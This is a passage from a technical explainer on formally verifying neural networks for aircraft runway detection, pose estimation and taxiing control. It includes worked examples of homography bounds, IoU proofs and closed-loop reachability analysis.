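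Durand and colleagues, from Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, start from the movement instead. A runway is almost flat, and two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that converts the position of each point in one image into its position in the other:

H = K · (R − t · nᵀ / d) · K⁻¹

The formula works from right to left. K⁻¹ turns a pixel into a line of sight, the bracket finds the direction from the moved camera to the same point on the ground, and K turns that direction back into a pixel. The last step divides the result by its third coordinate, which makes distant things appear smaller. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t describes its change of position, n is the direction perpendicular to the ground, and d is the distance from the camera to the ground.

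The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing comes into view or disappears behind something else. When the camera changes position, the formula is exact only for flat surfaces, so a hangar beside the runway would move differently in the image than the formula predicts. When the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the ground, so it also holds for hills and buildings.

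Yaw, a turn to the left or right, gives the simplest case. Let s be a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the image, f the focal length in pixels and a the yaw angle. After the turn, that pixel shows what was originally at this distance from the centre:

s₀ = f · (s + f · tan a) / (f − s · tan a)

At the centre of the image, s is zero and the shift is f · tan a. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a yaw of one degree shifts the centre by 17.5 pixels. At 500 pixels from the centre the shift is 22 pixels, so the yaw stretches the image as well as moving it sideways.

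LARD 2.0's 1,024-pixel sample images have a focal length of about 887 pixels, so one degree of yaw shifts objects at the centre of the image by 15.5 pixels. That is more than twice the width of a runway in the image when seen from 6 km away.

### Straight lines around every pixel

The shifted position usually falls between pixels, so the software calculates the new value from the four nearest ones. As the camera turns, a pixel's value traces a curve that rises when a white marking passes and falls again afterwards. A verifier needs straight lines that enclose this curve, and Durand and colleagues find them in stages:

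1. They calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles.
2. They fit a straight line that lies on or below the samples, as close to them as possible. Between two samples, the curve might still dip below the line.
3. They calculate a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change as the angle changes. This limits how far the curve can dip.
4. They lower the line by that amount, which makes it a valid bound for every angle in the range.

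If J is the height of the line above the curve, which is negative where the line is safely below, then between two neighbouring samples a₁ and a₂:

J ≤ ½ · [J(a₁) + J(a₂) + L · (a₂ − a₁)]

Suppose the line is level and touches the curve at both samples, so J is zero there. In the example with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the picture moves 17.5 pixels per degree. Between a black and a white neighbour, the value can change by 1 for each pixel of movement, so L is 17.5 per degree. With samples 0.01 degrees apart, the curve can dip by up to 0.09 below the line, and ten times as many samples would reduce this to 0.009. The program adds samples where the possible dip is too large, then repeats the procedure for an upper line and for every pixel. It uses two line segments above and two below the curve, because two follow a bend more closely than one.

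Computing the bounds can take longer than the proof that uses them. On a benchmark network for small colour photographs, computing the bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds and verifying the network took 41 seconds.

The bounds are only valid if L is large enough. Durand and colleagues published corrections to their code in April 2026, one of which added a missing term to L: the steepness of the line itself, which is zero in the example above but generally isn't. Without this term, a pixel could cross its supposed bound and the verifier could report a false proof. They did not say in the corrections whether any published result changed. A certification authority would therefore have to examine the program that describes the image changes as carefully as it examines the verifier.

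### The runway results

The team applied the method to a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They trained it on LARD images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. The classifier was right on 594 of 656 test images but missed 26 of the 187 visible runways. The team had made the task easier by leaving out every image in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels.

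The verifier certified only 16% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of up to one degree. The training data included randomly shifted, rotated and distorted images, but the training used no method designed to make the network robust.

The remaining 84% and 99% may include timeouts as well as cases where camera movement would fool the classifier, because even a complete verifier can run out of time. The team does not separate timeouts from counterexamples for the runway classifier. In its tests on a larger benchmark network with yaw of up to five degrees, the verifier certified 6 of 100 images and gave no answer for 50.

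A counterexample can also be an artefact of the bounds. The lines leave a small gap around each pixel's curve, and the pixels can vary independently within that gap. Venus, which this team also used, may therefore find a combination of pixel values that the network misclassifies but no camera movement would produce. Running the network on images from the actual range of movement would show whether it really fails.

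The 16% looks odd given the geometry. If the shrunken images have a 60-degree field of view, their focal length is only about 28 pixels. Moving the camera 10 cm sideways would then shift the image of a runway 1,000 m away by about 0.003 pixels. Even the nearest ground visible to a level camera 15 m up would shift by only a tenth of a pixel. The team does not report the camera height or focal length used in the test, so the actual shifts may have been larger. But if they were this small, many of the images probably went uncertified because of the method's limits, not because the network misclassified them.

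One degree of rotation is a more demanding test, although it still moves the centre of such an image by only about half a pixel. Camera movement also brings a strip of scenery into the picture that the original photograph doesn't contain. The software has to fill this strip, for example with black or a reflection of the neighbouring pixels. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the team certified 34% of small colour photographs with black filling and 42% with reflection, so the result depends partly on the invented pixels at the edge.

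Shrinking the images probably made the proofs easier, so the percentages may be worse for full-size images. A runway that is seven pixels wide in the 1,024-pixel image is only about a fifth of a pixel wide in the 32-pixel version. The smaller network can't detect runways at the distances where a landing system would need to find them, and proofs about it don't apply to a network that can.

### Splitting the range of movement

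On a network that reads handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of images for yaw of up to one degree, 25% for up to five degrees and none for up to ten. They mention splitting as the usual remedy when the range of movement is too large for a proof. An engineer can divide the range into short intervals and run a separate proof for each. Shorter intervals help because a straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one. If every proof succeeds, the whole range is covered.

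Splitting each range into intervals and verifying every combination separately is impractical for noise, because every pixel has its own range. It is easier for yaw, which is a single number, so ten intervals require only ten queries. But a camera can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and using ten intervals for each of these six numbers would require a million queries per photograph.

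*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA intended for runway detection. Like the homography method, it samples each pixel's curve and adds a Lipschitz margin. Its developers replaced the step-by-step searches of an earlier tool, DeepG, with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels at once, which made the new tool up to 526 times faster. The added speed makes it practical to use more intervals, which the developers call a very effective way to tighten the bounds.

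Their tool handles images that rotate, shift, shear or change in scale, but not the full perspective change of a moving camera. They report significant numbers of proofs on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, for networks not specially trained to handle such movements. This suggests that some of the failures in earlier work came from loose bounds. But the experiments use benchmark classifiers, so they don't show that splitting would improve the runway result. Splitting also cannot produce a proof if the network gives a wrong answer anywhere in the range.

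### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the network through adversarial training, in which an attack program searches for a harmful change to each training image and the network then learns from the altered image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that such networks resist the attacks well, but verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time.

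The two-ReLU network from the explanation of verifiers shows why. Its output had to stay below 0.6. The true maximum was 0.5, but interval bounds could only prove that it was at most 1. No attack could push the output above 0.5, so adversarial training would have nothing to correct, and the quick interval proof would still fail.

Certified training adjusts the network's weights to lower the bound itself. At each step, the program calculates interval bounds for the network and changes the weights to reduce them. In the example, it would repeat this until the bound of 1 had fallen below 0.6. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best for this purpose, because they change more smoothly as the weights change. But keeping the bounds low also limits what the network can learn, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

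Newer methods mix the two approaches. One of them trains on a weighted average of the result of an attack and the result of the bound:

training value = (1 − α) · attack + α · bound

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure certified training. In the example, α = 0.5 would give 0.75. De Palma adds a second, adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network is trained to reproduce the teacher's last internal layer while keeping its own bounds low. This significantly improved the balance between accuracy and provable robustness on standard benchmarks, although certified networks still have lower ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

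Training with a verification method can work on networks with millions of weights. The CIFAR-100 networks in the 2025 competition are an example, and the winning tool proved half of the queries about them.

The evidence is much weaker for an aircraft camera. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a seven-layer network and, for TinyImageNet, a noise level of one shade out of 255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses images of no more than 64 by 64 pixels, and its complete verification ran on a cluster with four high-end graphics processors in each computer. De Palma's method, like most of this research, deals with noise in individual pixels. Durand and colleagues left robust training of a runway classifier against camera movement to future work, so nobody knows how far it would raise their 1%.

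An airworthiness applicant would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up. The Airbus classifier already misclassifies almost 15% of its test images, and a version with more proofs but more mistakes could be less safe.

### One photograph at a time

Even if the certified share reached 100%, each proof would cover only a set of images around a photograph that someone has collected and labelled. The next image from the camera will usually fall outside these sets, and neither splitting nor better training solves this problem.

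Suppose an Airbus test image shows a light fuselage with a pixel value of 0.7 against tarmac at 0.2. If the edge between them moves by a tenth of a pixel, the pixel it crosses changes by 0.05. That is the largest change allowed in the noise set for which the team certified 21% of the photographs, so any further movement takes the image outside that set. A tenth of a pixel in the shrunken image is less than one pixel in the original crop, and a taxiing aircraft can easily shift the image that much between two video frames.

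The certified share can be defended as an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new images. The 87.3% for brightness would be accurate to within about two percentage points if the test images were a random sample of the images the camera will take in service. But video frames from the same taxi run resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimate also does not identify the images on which the classifier would fail. Running the verifier in flight would not solve this, because a noise proof takes minutes and a camera may take 30 images a second.

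Local proofs are more useful during development. An engineer can compare two versions of a network by the share of images for which each is certified, or look for the kinds of image on which proofs fail. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training data, and Airbus has used analyses like the one by Elboher and colleagues to help develop more robust classifiers.

Proofs about camera movement come closer to covering actual flight because each covers a range of movement measured in physical units. If each proof covered 10 cm of forward movement, photographs taken every 10 cm could in principle cover a path without gaps. Along the LARD 2.0 approach, from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, that would take 57,200 photographs, each with a successful proof. Those proofs would cover only a single line towards one runway, with the light, weather and markings exactly as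 photographed.

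## Proving bounds on runway boxes and position estimates

Unlike a classifier's label, a runway box or position estimate can be slightly off and still be good enough to land with. An engineer therefore has to decide how much error to allow before running a verifier. The limit depends on how the next stage uses the output. A box has to contain the whole runway because the software crops the image to it before locating the corners. A position estimate has to be accurate enough for guidance. On a 3-degree descent path, a 20 m error in the distance to the runway puts the aircraft about 1 m too high or too low, which hardly matters 6 km away but may matter just before touchdown.

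### Why overlap is hard to bound

The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the area the two cover together:

IoU = overlap / (true area + predicted area − overlap)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5.

A verifier can bound the four edges of a predicted box because they are ordinary network outputs. Bounding the intersection over union (IoU) is harder because verifiers mostly handle linear properties, and the IoU formula multiplies lengths and then divides by an area that depends on the same edges.

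Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 on both axes, and a verifier has proved that each predicted edge is within 1 of the true one. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each part of the formula separately. The predicted box is between 8 and 12 wide and high, so its area is between 64 and 144. The overlap is between 8 and 10 wide and high, so its area is at least 64. This gives:

IoU ≥ 64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 64/180 ≈ 0.36

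No actual box scores this low, because the calculation combines the overlap of a small box with the area of a large one. The overlap is 64 only if the predicted box runs from 11 to 19, and the predicted area is 144 only if it runs from 9 to 21. The small box has the lowest actual score, 64/100 = 0.64, while the large one scores 100/144, or about 0.69. Every possible box therefore meets a requirement of 0.5, but plain interval arithmetic can't prove it.

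*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) showed how to calculate the worst-case intersection over union (IoU) exactly. Moving any edge of the predicted box towards its true position raises the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. In the worst box, every edge is therefore at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check.

### Results for a small runway detector

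The team, from Airbus and ONERA, tried this on a network that reads colour images of 256 by 256 pixels and outputs a single box. It has about 918,000 ReLUs, more than a hundred times as many as the Airbus object classifier. They bounded the box's edges with CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bound propagation. They tested on 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather and from about 600 m to 2 km away. The table gives the share of images for which they proved an IoU of at least 0.5.

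| Change to the image | Plain interval arithmetic for the IoU | Exact worst-case IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The exact calculation helps a great deal and takes almost no time compared with bounding the edges, but it is exact only for the edge ranges it is given. When the team replaced CROWN with a method that needs less computation and relies partly on interval bounds, the 97.2% in the first row fell to 8.3%, and with interval bounds alone they proved nothing.

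The image changes are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all the noise levels in the table are well below one shade of an 8-bit image, and the largest brightness change is about two shades. For the much smaller Airbus object classifier, most proofs succeeded even at brightness changes of 0.5.

Proofs failed more often when the aircraft was far away. In one distant image, a brightness change of half a shade lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of their experimental network, although the bound may be loose. Small boxes are also harder to get right. The runway boxes in the test images cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If the boxes were square, an IoU of 0.5 would allow every edge to be almost 4 pixels too far in for the largest box, but only 1.2 pixels for the smallest. The team does not specify at what distance a detector should have to be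 stable, or what IoU it should reach there.

The property also assumes that the true box stays fixed. That is reasonable for noise and lighting, but when the camera moves, the runway moves in the image too. A proof about camera movement would have to compare the predicted box with a true box whose position changes with the camera.

### A good overlap can still lose the corners

In the worked example, the box from 11 to 19 has an acceptable IoU of 0.64, but it cuts a strip off every side of the runway. Cropping the image to that box could remove all four corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that pose estimation becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. It therefore adds a measure called intersection over area, the overlap divided by the area of the true box, and requires it to equal 1, which means the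 predicted box must contain the whole true box.

If each predicted edge is within 1 of the true one, the software can move every edge outwards by 1 before cropping, and the crop will always contain the whole runway. In the example, the enlarged box is at most 14 wide and high, so its IoU is still at least 100/196, or 0.51. For a system that crops, bounds on the edges are therefore more useful than a proof about the IoU alone.

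### Detectors that propose many boxes

The network in these tests outputs one box, but common detectors such as the YOLO family output many, each with a confidence score, and several usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

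This adds a difficulty because small changes in the image can change which box scores highest. Suppose a verifier has proved that box A scores between 0.87 and 0.93 and box B between 0.83 and 0.89. Either could have the higher score, so the verifier has to show that both are acceptable. At an airport with parallel runways, it also has to show that the box for one runway never deletes the box for the other. That depends on the overlap between two predicted boxes, so eight edges are uncertain instead of four. With thousands of candidates, the number of possible outcomes grows quickly, and looser bounds leave more candidates that could score highest.

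Cohen and colleagues left non-maximum suppression and YOLO detectors to future work. The verification competition's YOLOv2 benchmark avoids part of the problem by requiring only one correct box. That requirement would be too weak for landing if a wrong box had a higher score and the software cropped to it.

### From corner errors to position errors

A position estimate depends on the corners through the geometry of the camera. In simplified form, a runway of width w at distance d appears f · w / d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. The software can turn this around:

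distance = f · w / (width in pixels)

With LARD 2.0's sample camera (f ≈ 887) and a runway 45 m wide, the runway is 6.7 pixels across at 6 km. If the network marks it one pixel too narrow, the calculated distance is about 7,060 m, an error of more than a kilometre. The same mistake causes an error of 26 m at 1 km and 2 m at 280 m. A fixed tolerance in pixels therefore allows much larger distance errors far from the runway than close to it.

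Some position and angle errors are also hard to tell apart. At 1 km, a one-pixel shift of the whole runway in the image could mean that the aircraft is 1.1 m further to the side or has turned by 0.065 degrees. The solver can separate these only by small differences in the runway's shape, so it may turn a corner error into a mixture of position and angle errors.

The corner-marking network is difficult to verify. Cohen and colleagues compare their detector results with those of a 2023 study by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, which examined a network that marks key points for estimating pose during landing. The key-point proofs succeeded on every image only up to a noise level of 10⁻⁸, about one 400,000th of a shade, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the detector. Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the lower limit for the combined system, but they call this naive. One problem is that uncertainty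 about the box makes the next network's crop uncertain too, so a proof about one fixed crop isn't enough.

### Dividing a pose tolerance among key points

Changliu Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University has worked with Boeing on proofs that start from the tolerable pose error. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that estimates the pose of a parked airliner relative to a camera. A network marks 23 known points on the aircraft, and a solver calculates the pose from them, as in a landing system.

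Their method calculates how much a small error in each point changes each of the six pose numbers. Near the correct answer, this relationship is approximately linear:

pose error ≈ M · key-point errors

The matrix M depends on the camera and the aircraft's pose. A limit on the pose error then becomes a set of linear limits on the 46 key-point coordinates. The verifiers available to the team couldn't check limits that link several points, so the team gave each point its own tolerance, chosen to keep the pose error within its limit for any combination of errors within those tolerances.

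Separate tolerances for each point rule out many acceptable estimates. Suppose two points mark the left and right edges of a runway, and its width may be wrong by no more than one pixel. If both points are three pixels too far right, the width is still correct. But a separate tolerance for each point can be only half a pixel, because the errors might go in opposite directions.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) checks all the points together. For each point, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores for where the point might be, and the software picks the pixel with the highest score. The verifier first calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce. A mixed-integer program then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest-scoring pixels would violate the combined limits. If there are none, the property holds. If it finds any, the result is unknown,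 because the set also includes heatmaps that the network can't produce.

The program needs a yes/no variable for each of the 4,096 pixels in each of the 23 heatmaps, or 94,208 in total. Most of these pixels can never have the highest score, since their maximum possible score is below another pixel's minimum. The team removed the variables for those pixels, which typically left about 50.

They tested a network with 657,000 parameters on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They pasted people and vehicles into the images instead of adding noise. The table shows the results for one pasted object that doesn't cover the aircraft. The sampling column gives the share of images for which all 100 random variations stayed within the tolerance.

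| Tolerance: each angle / two axes / third axis | Usable images | Passed sampling | Proved jointly | Proved with separate tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° / 4 m / 20 m | 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° / 2 m / 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2° / 0.8 m / 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° / 0.4 m / 2 m | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

An image was usable only if the network's output on the unaltered version was accurate enough. At the strictest tolerance, more than half the images failed that condition, so the team proved robustness for only 10 of the original 200. Robustness was also harder to prove when objects covered part of the aircraft. With four such objects, the share of images proved robust fell to 51.6% at the loosest tolerance, although every image still passed the sampling test.

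The image sets contain every blend of the original picture with the altered ones, such as a picture with a half-transparent person, but not a picture with the person standing a metre further along. Luo and colleagues point out that blends describe brightness and contrast changes exactly but don't capture a moving object or camera.

The link from key points to pose is also approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the permitted errors grow. It is therefore least reliable at the loosest tolerance, where most of the proofs succeed. The 2024 method can shrink the permitted key-point errors as a precaution, but no proof shows that this margin is sufficient. Strictly, the proofs cover only the positions of the key points, not the final pose.

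Neither study derives its tolerances from a landing requirement. A runway detector that outputs four corners would have fewer coordinates to verify than a network that outputs 23 points, but less redundancy.

### Building a landing estimator around camera geometry

Another approach is to design the estimator so that its maximum error follows from the geometry. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) start with a formula for an ideal pinhole camera. Given the aircraft's pitch, height, sideways position and distance, the formula calculates where the runway's two edge lines appear in a black-and-white image. They write this formula as a neural network with hand-set weights.

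The system then works backwards from a camera image:

1. Before the flight, the designers divide the possible aircraft states into small regions. For each region, they calculate every pixel where a runway edge could appear.
2. In flight, the software applies each region's mask to the image, which removes everything outside those pixels.
3. It checks whether the remaining pixels form lines that a runway could produce from that region. The matching region must contain the aircraft's true state.
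4. An ordinary trained network estimates the state from the cleaned image. If its answer lies outside the matching region, the software uses the centre of the region instead.

The trained network can therefore be wrong without causing a large error. The maximum error depends on the size of the regions and on how much a change in the image affects the calculated state.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the image looks like a runway and no stray pixels appear close to the runway's edges. A parallel runway could violate the first condition, and snow or lights along the edge could violate the second. The model also leaves out roll and yaw.

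The team tested the system indoors with a model runway 30 cm long. The camera was 0.8 to 1 m above the runway and 1.6 to 1.8 m away, with its sideways position fixed. The team recorded 1,320 images and reported the final error for two of them, 0.0777 and 0.045, without giving units. Both errors were below the guaranteed maximum.

Preparing the 27 regions took about nine hours on a laptop processor, or 20 minutes per region. Splitting each of the six pose numbers into ten intervals would produce a million regions, which would take the same processor about 38 years to prepare at that rate. The work is easy to divide among many computers, but ten intervals would be far too coarse for an approach several kilometres long.

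### The 2026 pose estimator and its two-metre bound

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the idea to all six pose numbers and to any flat object of known shape. They describe the runway's threshold stripes and number as 19 polygons. A geometric model draws these polygons as the camera would see them from any pose, and they use the drawings to train a network that estimates the pose.

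They then test the network on a regular grid of poses and use the results to bound the error everywhere in between:

error ≤ (δ + η) · (A · B + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. A limits how much the image can change when the camera moves, and B limits how much the network's estimate can change when the image changes. The team keeps B small during training by restricting the weights. Finally, δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. For the runway markings, the calculation for position is:

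(0 + 50 mm) · (1 × 0.3976 + 1) + 1,963 mm ≈ 2,033 mm

The bound on rotation error is 31.45 degrees. The model runway measured only 30 by 10 cm, and the camera was between 1.2 and 4 m away. The bound on position error is larger than the shortest of those distances. The median errors were much smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. A finer grid would barely tighten the bounds, because they come almost entirely from the network's worst error.

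The value of A is a more serious problem. The formula requires a limit on how much the image changes for any movement, however small. But the model's images are black and white, so an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a pixel at the edge of a stripe from one to the other, and no finite value of A allows for that. Santa Cruz and colleagues use A = 1. To make the proof valid, they would have to count how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses and add the effect on the estimate.

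The experiments don't show whether the bound holds in practice between grid poses. The team compared the bound with errors at hundreds of thousands of poses, all from the grid. They also set δ to zero because no two grid poses produced the same image, but poses between them could still produce identical images.

The guarantee also requires the target to be flat and fully visible, so it no longer applies when the aircraft is close enough for the markings to leave the picture. It allows a limited number of wrong pixels anywhere in the image, but doesn't cover a large obstruction or a general change in lighting. The team also had to exclude camera angles from which the markings look the same as from another angle.

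The new network gave an estimate for all 10,000 runway poses in a comparison with conventional geometric solvers. One of the better conventional combinations gave a usable answer for 89.4% of them, but its median position error on those was only 23 mm. The network was more dependable but less accurate in ordinary cases. The conventional solvers had particular trouble at longer distances, where neighbouring stripes merged in the image.

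### Verifying afterwards or designing for a bound

Verification after training works with real photographs and existing networks, but its proofs cover only small changes to each photograph. For an estimator designed for verification, the proven error bound can cover every pose in a range, including poses nobody has photographed. That is closer to what a landing system needs, and a proof about the aircraft's flight path could use the bound directly.

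In exchange, the designer has to show that real images match the geometric model. A real runway has worn paint, tyre marks and shadows, so software first has to extract a clean black-and-white outline from the camera image. If that software uses a neural network, the designer needs separate evidence for that network. The restrictions that keep a designed estimator predictable may also make it less accurate, because a network that reacts weakly to changes in the image can miss real changes in position.

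The region-matching design of Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoids some of this trade-off because an accurate but unverified network estimates the position and the geometric check limits its error. The design can also detect some violations of its assumptions. If no region matches the image, the software detects that it cannot guarantee a position. But if a taxiway looks enough like the runway to match a region, the software may report a wrong position as guaranteed.

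## Proving that the aircraft stays on a safe path

An error by the network on one image matters only if it leads the aircraft somewhere unsafe. Whether it does depends on the controller, the aircraft's speed and the network's outputs for later images. Closed-loop verification therefore proves properties of the aircraft's path over time, accounting for how the camera, network, controller and flight dynamics affect one another.

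### The loop from image to movement

Every pass through the loop has the same steps:

aircraft state → camera image → network output → control command → next aircraft state

For taxiing, the aircraft's state can be described by two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading error. Local robustness concerns only the step from image to network output, so it is not enough to determine whether the aircraft is safe.

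Suppose a network always estimates that the aircraft is 2 m to the left of its true position. The network can still be robust, meaning that small changes in the image never alter its estimate. But the controller will hold the aircraft 2 m to the right of the centreline, outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

A network that lacks robustness can also be safe. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by this rule, with angles in degrees:

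steering angle = −0.74 · distance − 0.44 · heading error

If one distance estimate is 2 m off, the controller points the nose wheel about 1.5 degrees the wrong way. If it holds that command for a second, the aircraft turns by about 1.5 degrees and moves 6 cm sideways, and then the controller uses the next good estimates to steer it back. A robustness query would still count the image that produced the bad estimate as a failure.

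### A proof small enough to do by hand

Let e be the aircraft's distance from the centreline, positive to the right. The network's estimate of e is wrong by at most d. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft back by a fraction k of the estimated distance, with k between 0 and 1:

e′ = e − k · (e + error) = (1 − k) · e − k · error

In the worst case, the error pushes the aircraft outwards every time:

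|e′| ≤ (1 − k) · |e| + k · d

Subtracting d from both sides shows where this leads:

|e′| − d ≤ (1 − k) · (|e| − d)

The part of the distance that exceeds d shrinks by the same factor at every step. With k = 0.3, d = 0.5 m and a starting distance of 8 m from the line, the worst-case distances are 5.75, 4.18, 3.07, 2.30, 1.76 and 1.38 m. The aircraft is within Boeing's 1.5 m after six steps, and the bound continues to approach 0.5 m. An aircraft that starts within 0.5 m stays there. This is a simple case of reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could reach from a set of starting states.

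A verifier that handles each step separately can fail to prove this result. If the aircraft is anywhere within 8 m of the line, the estimate is anywhere within 8.5 m. A verifier that treats the two as unrelated includes the impossible case where an aircraft 8 m to the right steers as if it were 8.5 m to the left, which puts it at 8 + 0.3 · 8.5 = 10.55 m. Splitting the range of distances into narrow cells mostly solves the problem. For an aircraft between 7 and 8 m out, the estimate is at least 6.5 m, so the next distance is at most 8 − 0.3 · 6.5 = 6.05 m, close to the true limit of 5.75 m.

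Finding d is the hard part because it has to hold for every image the camera could take in a given state, and no simple formula describes all those images. Some researchers therefore replace the camera with an image model, a mathematical or learned function that turns an aircraft state into an image. Others replace both the camera and the network with either a limit on their combined error or a table of measured error rates.

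### Camera geometry written as a network

A runway has a known shape, so an engineer can calculate how it should look from any position. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) turn this calculation into a ReLU network with hand-set weights, an idea they reuse in their later region-matching estimator. They join this network to the one that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input, so an ordinary verifier can check properties defined over states instead of pixels.

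Perspective makes this difficult, because the camera formula divides by distance and a ReLU network can't divide one input by another. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state through the positions in the image where the runway's edge lines begin and end. The remaining calculation determines whether a runway line crosses any of a pixel's four sides, which makes the pixel white. This test compares the signs of a few sums, which ReLUs can do exactly. It takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for two lines in an image of 16 by 16 pixels.

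The aircraft in their experiment flies at a constant 25 m/s, always points towards the runway, and changes only its pitch. The proof then works as follows:

1. They divide the states into 4,096 small regions and calculate where the aircraft goes from the centre of each.
2. They let the network's command vary within a region by a set amount, and check whether the aircraft could then reach an unsafe state. They raise the amount until this check fails.
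3. A verifier checks that the real network's command never varies by more than the permitted amount within a region.

The third step took an average of 76 seconds per region. At that rate, all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report times for 100 random regions and for the first 500, and conclude that the network is safe.

That conclusion covers very little of a landing. The only condition defined as unsafe was a combination of one position, one height and a steep pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees). The check extended 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight at a tenth of a second per step. It also allowed commands to vary by up to 1.1 radians per second, which suggests that the property was easy to satisfy.

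The image model includes only two white lines on a black background, with no noise. Its size also grows with the number of pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image would need about 71 million ReLUs for each runway line, in addition to those in the network under test.

### A learned image generator

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce images like those the camera sees. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the second network tries to tell them from the training images. Training stops when the two kinds of image are hard to distinguish.

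The training set contained 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, each labelled with the aircraft's distance and heading error. The images show a 200 m stretch of one runway and measure 8 by 16 pixels, the input size of the taxiing network. The generator also takes two numbers that have no fixed meaning but account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

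Joining the generator to the taxiing network replaces 128 pixel values with four inputs. The team divided the possible distances and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands the network could produce from any state in the cell and any values of the extra numbers. The team then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next, and repeated this step to find where it could end up.

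The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within the runway's edges, 10 m either side of the centreline, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. For starting headings within 10 degrees of straight, the set of reachable cells shrinks over 16 seconds to a small area near the centre and then stops changing. In the unresolved cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably without enough room to turn.

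This result is much stronger than local robustness because it covers a whole range of aircraft states over time, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce. The team first let the extra numbers range from −1 to 1, then narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the original limits. An airworthiness authority would want to know what real conditions lie in the part they removed, but this can't be determined from the numbers because they have no physical meaning.

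Katz and colleagues measure how well the generator matches its training images. For each one, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The comparison used only training images, all from the same 200 m of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. In simulations, Boeing's TaxiNet had failed in morning light and at runway intersections, and this generator could probably reproduce neither condition.

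The earlier study that produced the taxiing network also found sequences of image noise that could steer the aircraft off the runway. That finding and the safety proof can both be true, because the proof covers only images from the generator, which doesn't produce those noise patterns.

### Image models that are easier to verify

Treating the state and the estimate as unrelated made the bound in the hand calculation too loose to be useful, and the same problem occurs with a learned generator. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak (2025) reduced it by composition and unrolling. Composition joins the generator, the controller and the equations of motion, so that the verifier tracks how they depend on one another. Unrolling chains several time steps and bounds them together, which stops slack from building up at each step.

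*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also verified the taxiing system and introduced a harder test in which a car has to brake for an obstacle. For 38% of the car's starting states, the verifier could neither prove safety nor find a failure.

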